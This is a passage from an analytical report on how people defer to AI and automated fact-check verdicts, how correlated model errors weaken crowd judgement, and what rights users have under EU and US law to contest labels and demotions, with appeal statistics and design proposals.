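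Later work confirms that people follow wrong verdicts but revises the finding that AI fact-checks bring no overall benefit. He et al. suggest three reasons for the difference: their chatbots had web search and instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were recent, and participants could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. The first is probably the most important, because their chatbots could confirm more than 80% of true headlines and ChatGPT 3.5 could not.

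Uncertain verdicts on false headlines also now have the opposite effect. ChatGPT often said that a story was possible but that it had no information, which some readers may have taken as mild support. A verdict of "unverifiable" after a live search sounds more like a warning.

The results from He and colleagues may still be too favourable to apply to ordinary chatbots, because the chatbots in their study were instructed to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes later research led by DeVerna in which giving models carefully selected evidence improved their verdicts more than using a more advanced model did.

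### Effects on posts without a label

A verdict can also change how people see posts that nobody has checked. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers can reasonably infer that an unmarked story has passed a check, although most have never been checked.

When few false posts are labelled, even a small rise in belief in the unlabelled ones can cancel out the labels' benefit. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28%. Suppose readers believe 40% of the false posts they see, and a platform labels 100 of 1,000 false posts. A 28% reduction would lower belief in those 100 to 28.8%, but if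 belief in the other 900 rose to 41.2%, the average across all 1,000 would still be about 40%.

MIT News reports that Pennycook's team ran two experiments with 6,739 people and found that "Verified" tags on true stories removed the problem. Community Notes can't use this remedy because X doesn't allow notes that confirm a claim.

Labels and warnings may also make people more sceptical in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments on fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These measures reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism, which can extend to accurate information.

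Warnings on other posts may make an accurate post without a label look verified, while constant talk of misinformation makes readers suspicious of it. Which of these two side effects is stronger probably depends on how many labels people see and whether any of them confirm a claim. Neither paper tested verdicts from chatbots, so the size of the effects there is uncertain.

### One good judge or 101 fair ones

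So far the question has been whether one person should defer. The answer can change when a group has to decide together, for instance by voting. Suppose an odd number of people, n, judge whether a claim is true. Each is right with probability p, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is

P = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This is the formula behind the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Individual mistakes are common, but they rarely line up well enough to win the vote.

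Now suppose that all 101 ask the same adjudicator, which is right 90% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because everyone is wrong whenever the adjudicator is wrong.

This can happen even if not everyone in the group defers. In the next table, some members copy the adjudicator and the rest judge for themselves.

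| Members who copy the adjudicator | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

Once 30 of the 101 members copy the adjudicator, the independent judgements of the other 71 barely affect the result. If the adjudicator is wrong, at least 51 of those 71 must be right to outvote the error, which happens about 3% of the time. This is a concern for Community Notes, because if raters in both camps consulted the same chatbot, the algorithm would treat their agreement as independent.

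A close vote deserves less confidence than these percentages suggest. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If the 101 judges split 51 to 50, the majority is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge, so the group should listen to the adjudicator.

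The case for the crowd fails if its members are worse than chance. If each member has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. This can happen with a misleading medical statistic that fools most people without training, and one competent adjudicator is then far better than any number of amateurs.

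It also fails if the judges aren't independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists independence among the theorem's assumptions and notes that shared errors can reduce or even reverse the majority's advantage. Suppose that all 101 people take their answer on some claims from the same news report, which is right 60% of the time, and judge the rest independently. If they rely on the report for more than about a fifth of claims, they would do better to defer to the adjudicator. People have always shared newspapers, rumours and prejudices, so dependence on a chatbot should be compared with the dependence that already exists.

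Voting can still improve accuracy somewhat when the voters are moderately dependent on one another. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that used the same language model but received different inputs. Each classifier was right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. A chatbot can also make a group's beliefs more accurate without replacing its members' judgement. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 1,265 people that added a language model to networks in which people also influenced one another.

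### Different models often make the same mistakes

Consulting different chatbots would not fully restore independence, because their errors overlap. If five models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. The overlap makes the vote less accurate than that.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.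 Errors may therefore become rarer as models improve without becoming more independent.

For true-or-false verdicts, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so what matters is whether they fail on the same claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles the verdict stage of a fact-checker. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

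effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, whereas models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Human raters provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, although this comparison may favour people because the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators. Some of the models are also fairly old.

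*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reliably identify it.

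Shared errors also affect research that uses one model to check another, as Wack and Warren did with Grok's verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

### Whether chatbots teach people to check claims

Following a chatbot's verdicts would be less worrying if people also learned to check claims for themselves. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The study used real photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a 2020 Amish parade captioned as showing newly registered voters in 2024.

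Some participants received no correction, while others received links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot led people through five steps instead of starting with a verdict. It asked whether the picture matched the caption, whether the evidence matched the caption, where the claim came from and what the surrounding evidence suggested, and then it summed up. If a chatbot can teach people to check claims, this one should have had a good chance of doing so.

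One of the three corrections produced the largest immediate improvement in discernment, though only 0.097 of a standard deviation. The other two, the links and the written explanation, had no statistically significant effect on discernment. All three made people slightly less willing to share false claims, by about 0.12 of a standard deviation.

When participants judged claims without help a week later, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Relative to people who had received no correction, its score had fallen by 0.100 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.090, not significant by the usual standard). The links and explanation groups had hardly changed.

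Jaidka and colleagues see signs that the chatbot caused a real decline, including in India on claims it had never discussed. The combined result supports a milder reading, because the chatbot group started the week about 0.07 points ahead and most of a 0.100-point fall would be the loss of that lead. Some tests within India and Singapore found larger declines, but the American data showed no consistent effect, and the differences between countries could be due to chance. The combined test had only 49% power, meaning it would detect a real effect of this size about half the time.

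The study is good evidence that one conversation doesn't teach a lasting skill, but only weak evidence that it damages existing skill. It used a model from 2024, and each participant who used the chatbot received only a brief lesson. Teaching people to check claims is difficult by any method. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person course in India that produced no measurable improvement.

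Two other experiments had more troubling results. In one, 894 people in the United States and India got political information either from a chatbot or as a list with the same content. Those who used the chatbot felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at spotting misinformation. In the other, people discussed news with a persuasive AI for a month. Their accuracy rose while they had the system, but four weeks after losing it they did worse than at the start. Only 67 people completed that experiment, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

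### Predicted harms

Experiments have measured people following wrong verdicts and models sharing errors, but wider harms to public knowledge are still mostly predictions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, warn about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or biases. They expect these to accumulate and make knowledge less accurate and more uniform. Readers who might check an obviously made-up claim probably won't check a slightly wrong summary.

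This is plausible, since millions of people now consult a few models with overlapping errors. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such harms are hard to measure. To demonstrate them, researchers would need to track people's beliefs over several years and separate the influence of chatbots from that of news, schools and other people.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, moved towards language models' answers after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Three older models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. He then examined human forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch.

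Human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but forecasts also move towards the truth as events unfold. After Spiro allowed for that, he found no significant additional effect from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were far more accurate. The result doesn't confirm the prediction, and it gives little reassurance about people who know less than these forecasters.

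Long-term loss of skill is also uncertain. The month-long experiment with 67 people is cause for concern, but nobody in these studies relied on chatbots for years. A nurse who stops checking routine claims might lose the habit of checking, or she might have more time to check the claims that affect her patients. To find out, researchers would need to test people's unaided judgement repeatedly and compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use chatbots.

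### Whom people trust to judge

A verdict can only correct someone who gives it some weight, so public trust matters as well as accuracy. Glauser describes a 2025 study by Cameron Martel and colleagues in which both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning participants preferred expert fact-checkers to ordinary people. But they considered a lay jury at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large enough, its members had consulted one another and it represented political groups equally.

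Community Notes meets these conditions only in part, because its raters mostly don't discuss notes with one another. But people who talk before voting no longer judge independently. They may share useful evidence, or they may all adopt the most confident member's mistake. A jury that the public finds more legitimate could therefore be less accurate.

Glauser points out that much less is known about trust in AI fact-checkers. People's stated trust may also be a poor predictor of their behaviour. In Martel's earlier study of warning labels, even people who distrusted fact-checkers shared over 16% less misinformation when they saw labels.

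Research by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, found that among people with little trust in news organisations, warning labels attributed to AI reduced trust in headlines more than labels from other sources did. AI might therefore be able to correct people who dismiss a journalist's fact-check. But if the AI is wrong, a journalist may find it hard to correct those same people.

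## Legal rights to contest a verdict and how appeals turn out

In an invented case, a pharmacist in Ghent posts that the authorities have recalled a children's cough syrup. The recall is real, but a claim-matching program links her post to an old hoax about the same brand. The platform labels the post false and lowers it in other people's feeds without an employee looking at it. She has the official recall notice, but whether she can make the platform read it depends largely on where she lives.

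### Reasons, a complaint and an outside body

European Union law gives people the most rights to contest a verdict. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets them demand an explanation, an internal review and an independent opinion, according to the final text published by the Council of the EU.

The explanation comes under Article 17. A platform that restricts a post's visibility because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons, and the article names demotion as one such restriction. The duty applies from the day the restriction starts. The statement must cover:

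- the type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and in which countries;
- the facts the platform relied on, including whether somebody reported the post;
- any use of software to find the post or make the decision;
- the law or rule that the post broke, and why;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

Without such a notice, she might mistake the demotion for a lack of reader interest. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, points out that platforms adopted demotion partly to avoid ruling on what is true, so the most debatable cases received the least visible penalty. He concludes that the DSA in effect prohibits secret demotion, with limited exceptions. Notices can also help authors as a group. When YouTube began showing creators in 2018 which of their videos could not earn advertising money, the creators noticed inconsistencies and protested.

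The statement must give the facts behind the decision, which in her case should include the old fact-check, but it doesn't have to include a score or a threshold. A platform might send only a line about "false information". She would have a good argument that this is inadequate, because Article 17 requires reasons specific enough for an author to use her remedies, and she can't show that the match is wrong if she doesn't know what the program matched her post to.

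Article 20 lets her complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. If the complaint shows that the post didn't break the rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means". However, a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends could arguably satisfy this requirement.

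Under Article 21 she can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body without first complaining to the platform. This costs her nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. It must be independent of both sides and can't tie its members' pay to results. It can't impose a binding settlement. She can also go to court at any stage if national law gives her a claim.

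Article 17 applies to all companies that host users' content, but small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21. An author on a small forum may therefore receive reasons for a decision but be able to contest it only in court.

### When a lower ranking counts as a demotion

Every feed ranks some posts below others, so the law must distinguish a penalty from an ordinary low ranking. Leerssen proposes treating demotion as an adjustment made after the system has scored a post's relevance from engagement. In the earlier example, the post that lost 80% of its 0.9 score would count as demoted, but a post that scored 0.2 from the start would not, although the two might rank in nearly the same place.

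Under this definition, the pharmacist has a clear case, but an author who loses readers because of a source score may not. If a platform imports a list of unreliable sites and lowers the ranking of everything they publish, it is acting against identifiable posts and should give each author a reason. If it retrains its ranking model to prefer sources with certain features, it may owe the public only a general description of its main ranking criteria under Article 27, even though an author can lose just as many readers this way.

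If a platform's terms provide for demoting posts rated false, the platform is enforcing its own rule when it demotes one. This weakens another argument it might make, that false posts don't break its terms and are merely ranked lower. Platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, and the rest to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

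### Labels, crowd notes and chatbot replies

It is less clear whether she can contest the label. A label alone doesn't move the post, so a strict reading of Article 17 excludes it, and most companies appear to read it that way. However, the European Commission's *API and Schema*, which explains how platforms submit their statements of reasons to a public database, lists both labelled and demoted content as visibility restrictions. A DSA reporting form published by eToro (2025), an investment platform, also has separate columns for complaints about demotions and about labels. These technical documents can't change the law, but they support her argument that Article 17 covers labels. She may not need that argument, because the label and the demotion rest on the same verdict, and a platform that withdraws the demotion has little reason to keep the label.

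A Community Note would probably give her none of these rights, because it doesn't lower a post in the feed, and users write and rate it. The DSA's duties cover moderation by the company, not by communities that moderate themselves independently. X and Meta would struggle to claim that their notes are independent, because each company runs the algorithm, sets the threshold for showing a note and displays it, and SpaceXAI's program writes many of the notes on X. Even if a court treated the note as the company's act, she would still have to show that adding a correction restricts her post's visibility.

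The DSA does apply to notes in another way, because it requires very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks their services create. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that X was relying on Community Notes instead of ordinary moderation of false information, and that the Commission had opened formal proceedings that partly concern whether X does enough about disinformation. Such a case could force X to change its methods, but it would not produce a decision on the pharmacist's post.

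A reply from Grok that calls the recall a hoax doesn't restrict her post either. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content, but a statement isn't illegal merely because it is false. The reply might be defamatory if it accused the pharmacist of inventing recalls, but merely denying the recall harms nobody's reputation. Article 16 may also not cover Grok's replies, because the DSA's hosting rules concern material that users provide, and the company that owns X generates the replies itself. Going to court may be a better option. In 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

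Article 16 is more useful to the teacher in the first section, who was falsely accused of assault in a viral post. She has to explain in her report why the accusation is false and illegal. The platform must then decide diligently and tell her the result and how to challenge it. If it leaves the post up, she can use the same complaint system and settlement bodies as an author. The platform risks losing its protection from liability only if a diligent company could recognise from her report that the post is illegal, without a detailed legal examination. A bare denial may not meet that test, and a letter from the police clearing her would be much stronger.

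### The data-protection route

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

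The pharmacist's main obstacle is the requirement to show a significant effect. Typical examples are a refused loan or a rejected job application, and losing readers for one post is usually less serious. Someone whose work depends on the account can meet the requirement more easily.

Two judgments on credit scoring have made the article more useful. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied a number. The Court held that producing the number is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

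By analogy, a company that supplies credibility scores could be making decisions about the people it scores if platforms follow those scores closely. The analogy is limited because a place in a feed is not a contract. The GDPR also protects only human beings, so a newspaper company could not use it, though a blogger who writes under her own name might.

The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025 concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest against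 the person's. This is a right to a counterfactual explanation, as described in the first section, and it has the same weakness. The pharmacist could learn which input led to the demotion, but she would still need somebody to look at the recall notice.

The closest case to hers is that of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher who posted on X about the EU's proposed law on child sexual abuse material. X's software wrongly connected the post with such material, and X made his account harder to find. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for him in two related cases. It found that X had not given him the reasons the DSA requires, and that the restriction was an automated decision with a significant effect on him, in part because he used the account professionally. The rulings show that a demotion can meet the Article 22 threshold, but they don't bind courts elsewhere, and an occasional user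 with 40 followers might not get the same result.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions. A company could then claim that a contract made automation necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. This would make it easier for a platform to defend automated moderation as part of its contract with users. The article would still apply only to significant decisions, and it would keep the right to contest them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can take effect.

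Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but it probably won't help her. It applies when a decision significantly affects someone and relies on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The list doesn't include ordinary moderation or fact-checking. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. Even people whom Article 86 covers may therefore have to wait to use it effectively.

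### The same post in the United States

If the pharmacist lived in Ohio, no general federal law would entitle her to an explanation of the verdict, an internal appeal or an outside review. She could use whatever appeal form the platform offered. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms moderate posts and required them to explain individual decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for fuller analysis.

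The majority's reasoning in that case favours platforms. When a company applies its own standards to promote or demote posts in a feed, the First Amendment protects the result as expression, much as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. The government can't rebalance the feed just because it dislikes the mix. The Court did not decide whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

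This approach makes sense because a government that can order a platform to restore a true post about a recall could also order it to restore propaganda or bury criticism of a minister. But the approach leaves people like the pharmacist dependent on the company's goodwill, even if they can prove that it made a mistake.

Courts have also rejected legal challenges to fact-check labels. The television journalist John Stossel sued Meta and its fact-checkers for defamation over labels on two of his videos about climate change, including "missing context" and "partly false". A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2022, in part because it considered the labels protected opinion. A judgement about missing context is hard to prove false. A flat statement that no recall took place is easier to disprove, but the pharmacist would also have to show that it damaged her reputation.

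Defamation law is better suited to false statements about a person, and several people have sued over such statements by chatbots. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August, so no court ruled on the claim, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Google replied that most of his claims concerned errors by its older chatbot Bard, and that it had addressed those errors in 2023.

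The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, the product carried warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown fault or harm. A false reply posted publicly beneath someone's own post could support a stronger case, since many people might see and believe it. A public figure would also have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so it helps to report the error and keep a record of the company's response.

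### How often appeals succeed

Europe's system has existed long enough to produce figures. They count different things, as the table shows.

| Who decided | Cases counted | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on internal appeals over about two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Settlement bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed cases among more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
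| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |
| User Rights, after substantive legal review in 2025 | Not stated | 72.1% |
| User Rights, all proceedings concluded in 2025 | Not stated | 84.4% |

The first two rows come from the European Commission. Platforms reversed almost 50 million of their own decisions, nearly a third of those contested. People got a post or an account back, or had a penalty lifted, without paying a lawyer.

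The next two rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre, a settlement body based in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision for the user. It made 7,378 default decisions, mostly in disputes about suspended accounts. Adding these to the 1,714 users who won after a review gives users a success rate of 88%, but a default means only that the platform didn't cooperate. The Centre was able to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and it sided with the user in only 35% of those it reviewed.

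User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, has the same problem. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues examine its decisions on restricted content that it expected the platform to supply. They report that 66% of these decisions rested on missing information, and complainants won nearly all of those. The 72.1% figure is therefore a better guide than 84.4% to how often User Rights disagreed with a platform on the merits. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that outside review is needed.

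The bodies' business model may also bias them toward users. Users choose the body and platforms pay most of the costs, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases. The independence rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. However, platforms can easily answer a charge of bias by supplying the content and their reasons, and in most cases at Appeals Centre Europe they did not do so.

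### Misinformation appeals

Most of these disputes have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. They concern nudity, hate speech, scams and suspended accounts. The only separate figures for misinformation here come from Appeals Centre Europe, and they look quite different:

- Of 310 decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation, the Centre overturned 96, or 31%. For all types of content left up, it overturned 63%.
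- Its totals imply that it upheld all 12 removals for misinformation that it reviewed. For all removed content, it overturned 52%.

Twelve cases is a very small sample. If platforms were wrong in 20% of such removals, there would still be about a 7% chance of finding no errors in 12 cases. The result for posts left up is more reliable, but it doesn't mean that 69% of them were accurate, because Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies. A platform may have no rule against a false post about a minister's voting record, for example.

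The pharmacist could lose under this test. If the platform's policy is to demote posts that match a fact-check, she wins by showing that her post was wrongly matched. But if the fact-check itself had been wrong, the platform could reply that it had applied its policy correctly. A body that looks only at the policy might agree, without anyone having considered whether the recall took place.

The figures also include almost no cases like hers, because the Centre only began accepting disputes about demoted content and warning screens in March 2026, the last month the report covers. The Centre doesn't handle disputes about X. It also doesn't rule on whether content is illegal, so the teacher would have to frame her complaint as a breach of the platform's rules on harassment. The Commission's database can't supply the missing figures, because platforms can choose whether to tag a decision with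 the keyword for misinformation.

### What platforms do with the decisions

A favourable decision has no effect until the platform acts on it. Eder and colleagues report that platforms acted in line with User Rights' recommendations in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

These rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change, and cases that the platform conceded at the start. A second measure counts how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform conceded or because it carried out a decision in their favor. That rate was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta, so a user may win a decision against Meta and still be very unlikely to see anything change.

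Platforms conceded early in 35.8% of completed cases. User Rights sends the complaint to the platform first, so the platform can correct its decision before anyone rules on the merits. One platform conceded more than half of its cases and another about 2%. An early concession would be the best result for the pharmacist, because an employee who compares her recall notice with the old hoax could settle the matter in minutes. A full decision from Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and by then a warning about cough syrup is of little use.

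Appeals Centre Europe has no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three organisations that monitor hate speech, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In March 2026, a media development organisation submitted a dispute over a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

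Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding decisions are still valuable. Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, which in his view includes considering each decision and reporting what they did. The decisions also reveal patterns that regulators can use when they examine a platform's systemic risks. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he isn't neutral, and he concedes that most of the content in those 1,000 disputes remains online. His argument is stronger for regulators than for authors, since penalizing a platform two years later doesn't restore an author's post. A well-reasoned decision might still help an author in court.

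### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and those who did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to do so. The 30% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often platforms make wrong decisions.

Suppose a platform takes 1,000,000 decisions and 50,000 of them are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Appeals come from 20% of the people it wrongly penalised and 2% of the other 950,000, so the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer reverses the 10,000 wrong decisions and upholds the rest, which gives a reversal rate of 10,000 / 29,000, or about 34%. That is almost seven times the error rate, and 40,000 wrong decisions still stand because nobody appealed them.

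In general, if e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly penalised people who appeal and b the share of everyone else who appeals, a perfect reviewer produces

reversal rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The same reversal rate is compatible with very different error rates, as these examples with 1,000,000 decisions show.

| Wrong decisions | Wrongly penalised people who appeal | Others who appeal | Reversal rate | Errors that stand |
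|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 34% | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 2% | 34% | 40,000 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 9.5% | 34% | 160,000 |

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer in the main example trusted the software too much and missed half of the justified appeals, the reversal rate would fall to 17% and 45,000 errors would stand. Worse review would therefore make the platform look more accurate. A platform that reversed every appealed decision would have a reversal rate of 100%, whatever its error rate.

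Outside bodies receive an even less typical set of cases, because an author has to know that the body exists and care enough to fill in a form, and campaign groups can pick their clearest examples. They also receive very few cases compared with the number of decisions platforms make. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counts 353.12 million moderation actions that eight large platforms reported in the database's first 100 days. At that rate, the platforms made as many decisions every four or five minutes as Appeals Centre Europe issued in a year.

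To estimate the error rate, someone would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested. Article 15 of the DSA comes close to requiring this by obliging platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Those indicators would be more informative than any reversal rate, unless a platform calculates them from its successful appeals.

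## Designing a review that can change the verdict

If the platform agrees to review the Ghent pharmacist's post about the recalled cough syrup, the review needs six parts: notice of the decision, the reasons and evidence behind it, a way to object, a reviewer independent of the first decision, the power to reverse it, and correction of every copy of the verdict. If any part is missing, the label may stay even though she is right.

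### The parts of a review

Notice comes first because nobody appeals a decision they don't know about. The reasons given to the woman in the port town should identify the old fact-check that her claim was matched to, so that she disputes the match instead of trying to prove that the recall took place. They should also show how the software rewrote her claim, because she would see at once that it had dropped her town.

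The objection process has to let people submit evidence. A "disagree" button gives the reviewer nothing new, whereas a link to a recall notice could settle the matter. The platform also has to decide who may object, since allowing only authors to do so would exclude a teacher falsely accused in someone else's claim. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* lists four choices that Lyons and colleagues would have designers make in advance: who can contest, what they can contest, who is accountable and what type of review applies.

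Without an independent reviewer, the appeal may repeat the original mistake. How independent the reviewer needs to be depends on the complaint. The organisation that wrote the old fact-check didn't match it to the pharmacist's post, so it could fairly judge whether the fact-check covers the post, but it would be a poor judge of whether the fact-check was wrong. The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the decision, including when the platform followed its policy correctly but the fact-check was mistaken, because otherwise a finding in her favour is only advice.

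Correcting every copy of a verdict is the step platforms can most easily overlook. Removing the label from the pharmacist's post leaves the same label on posts by authors who didn't appeal. The platform may also have lowered those authors' credibility scores, and a chatbot may have saved the verdict and repeated it to people who asked.

*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software suspended Native American users because it did not accept surnames such as Brown Eyes and Lone Hill as real. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but individual appeals didn't change the software. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

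To avoid this, a platform can keep a record of every post, score and saved answer that depends on each verdict. If the verdict is wrong, it can correct all of them together. If the verdict is right but a post was wrongly matched to it, the platform should recheck similar matches without clearing posts that do repeat the hoax. Restoring a post's rank won't bring back the readers it lost, so the platform should also send the correction to people who saw the label.

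### Google's Reviewed Claims

Google's Reviewed Claims feature, which ran from November 2017 to January 2018, lacked several of these parts. When someone searched for certain news publishers by name, a panel beside the results listed fact-checks of claims in the publisher's articles. Some named the publisher, while for others, software had apparently matched an article to an existing fact-check of a similar claim.

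For *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’*, Lurie and Mustafaraj searched Google for 1,150 partisan or unreliable websites in January 2018. Google showed a total of 221 fact-checks beside 59 of them. Of these fact-checks, 128 never mentioned the publisher they appeared beside, which is strong evidence that Google used claim matching, which its documentation had not disclosed.

The matching was often poor. In *The Challenges of Algorithmically Assigning Fact-checks*, Lurie (2019) examined 118 of the software's matches and judged 21% irrelevant to the article. The estimate is rough because she labelled them alone. Three students who rated 30 of the matches reached only fair to moderate agreement at first and judged just 14 relevant, though their agreement rose substantially after they discussed their answers. Crowd workers who rated six matches were more lenient. This may help explain the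 errors, since Google's published method trained its software on crowd workers' judgements.

Publishers had nobody suitable to appeal to about a match. Google's help page advised them to contact the fact-checker, who had not made the match, or to use a feedback link. The *Washington Post* told the *Daily Caller*, a conservative site, that the *Post*'s fact-check had never mentioned the site and that the *Post* couldn't explain the match. When the technology site Gizmodo asked who read the feedback, Google declined to answer.

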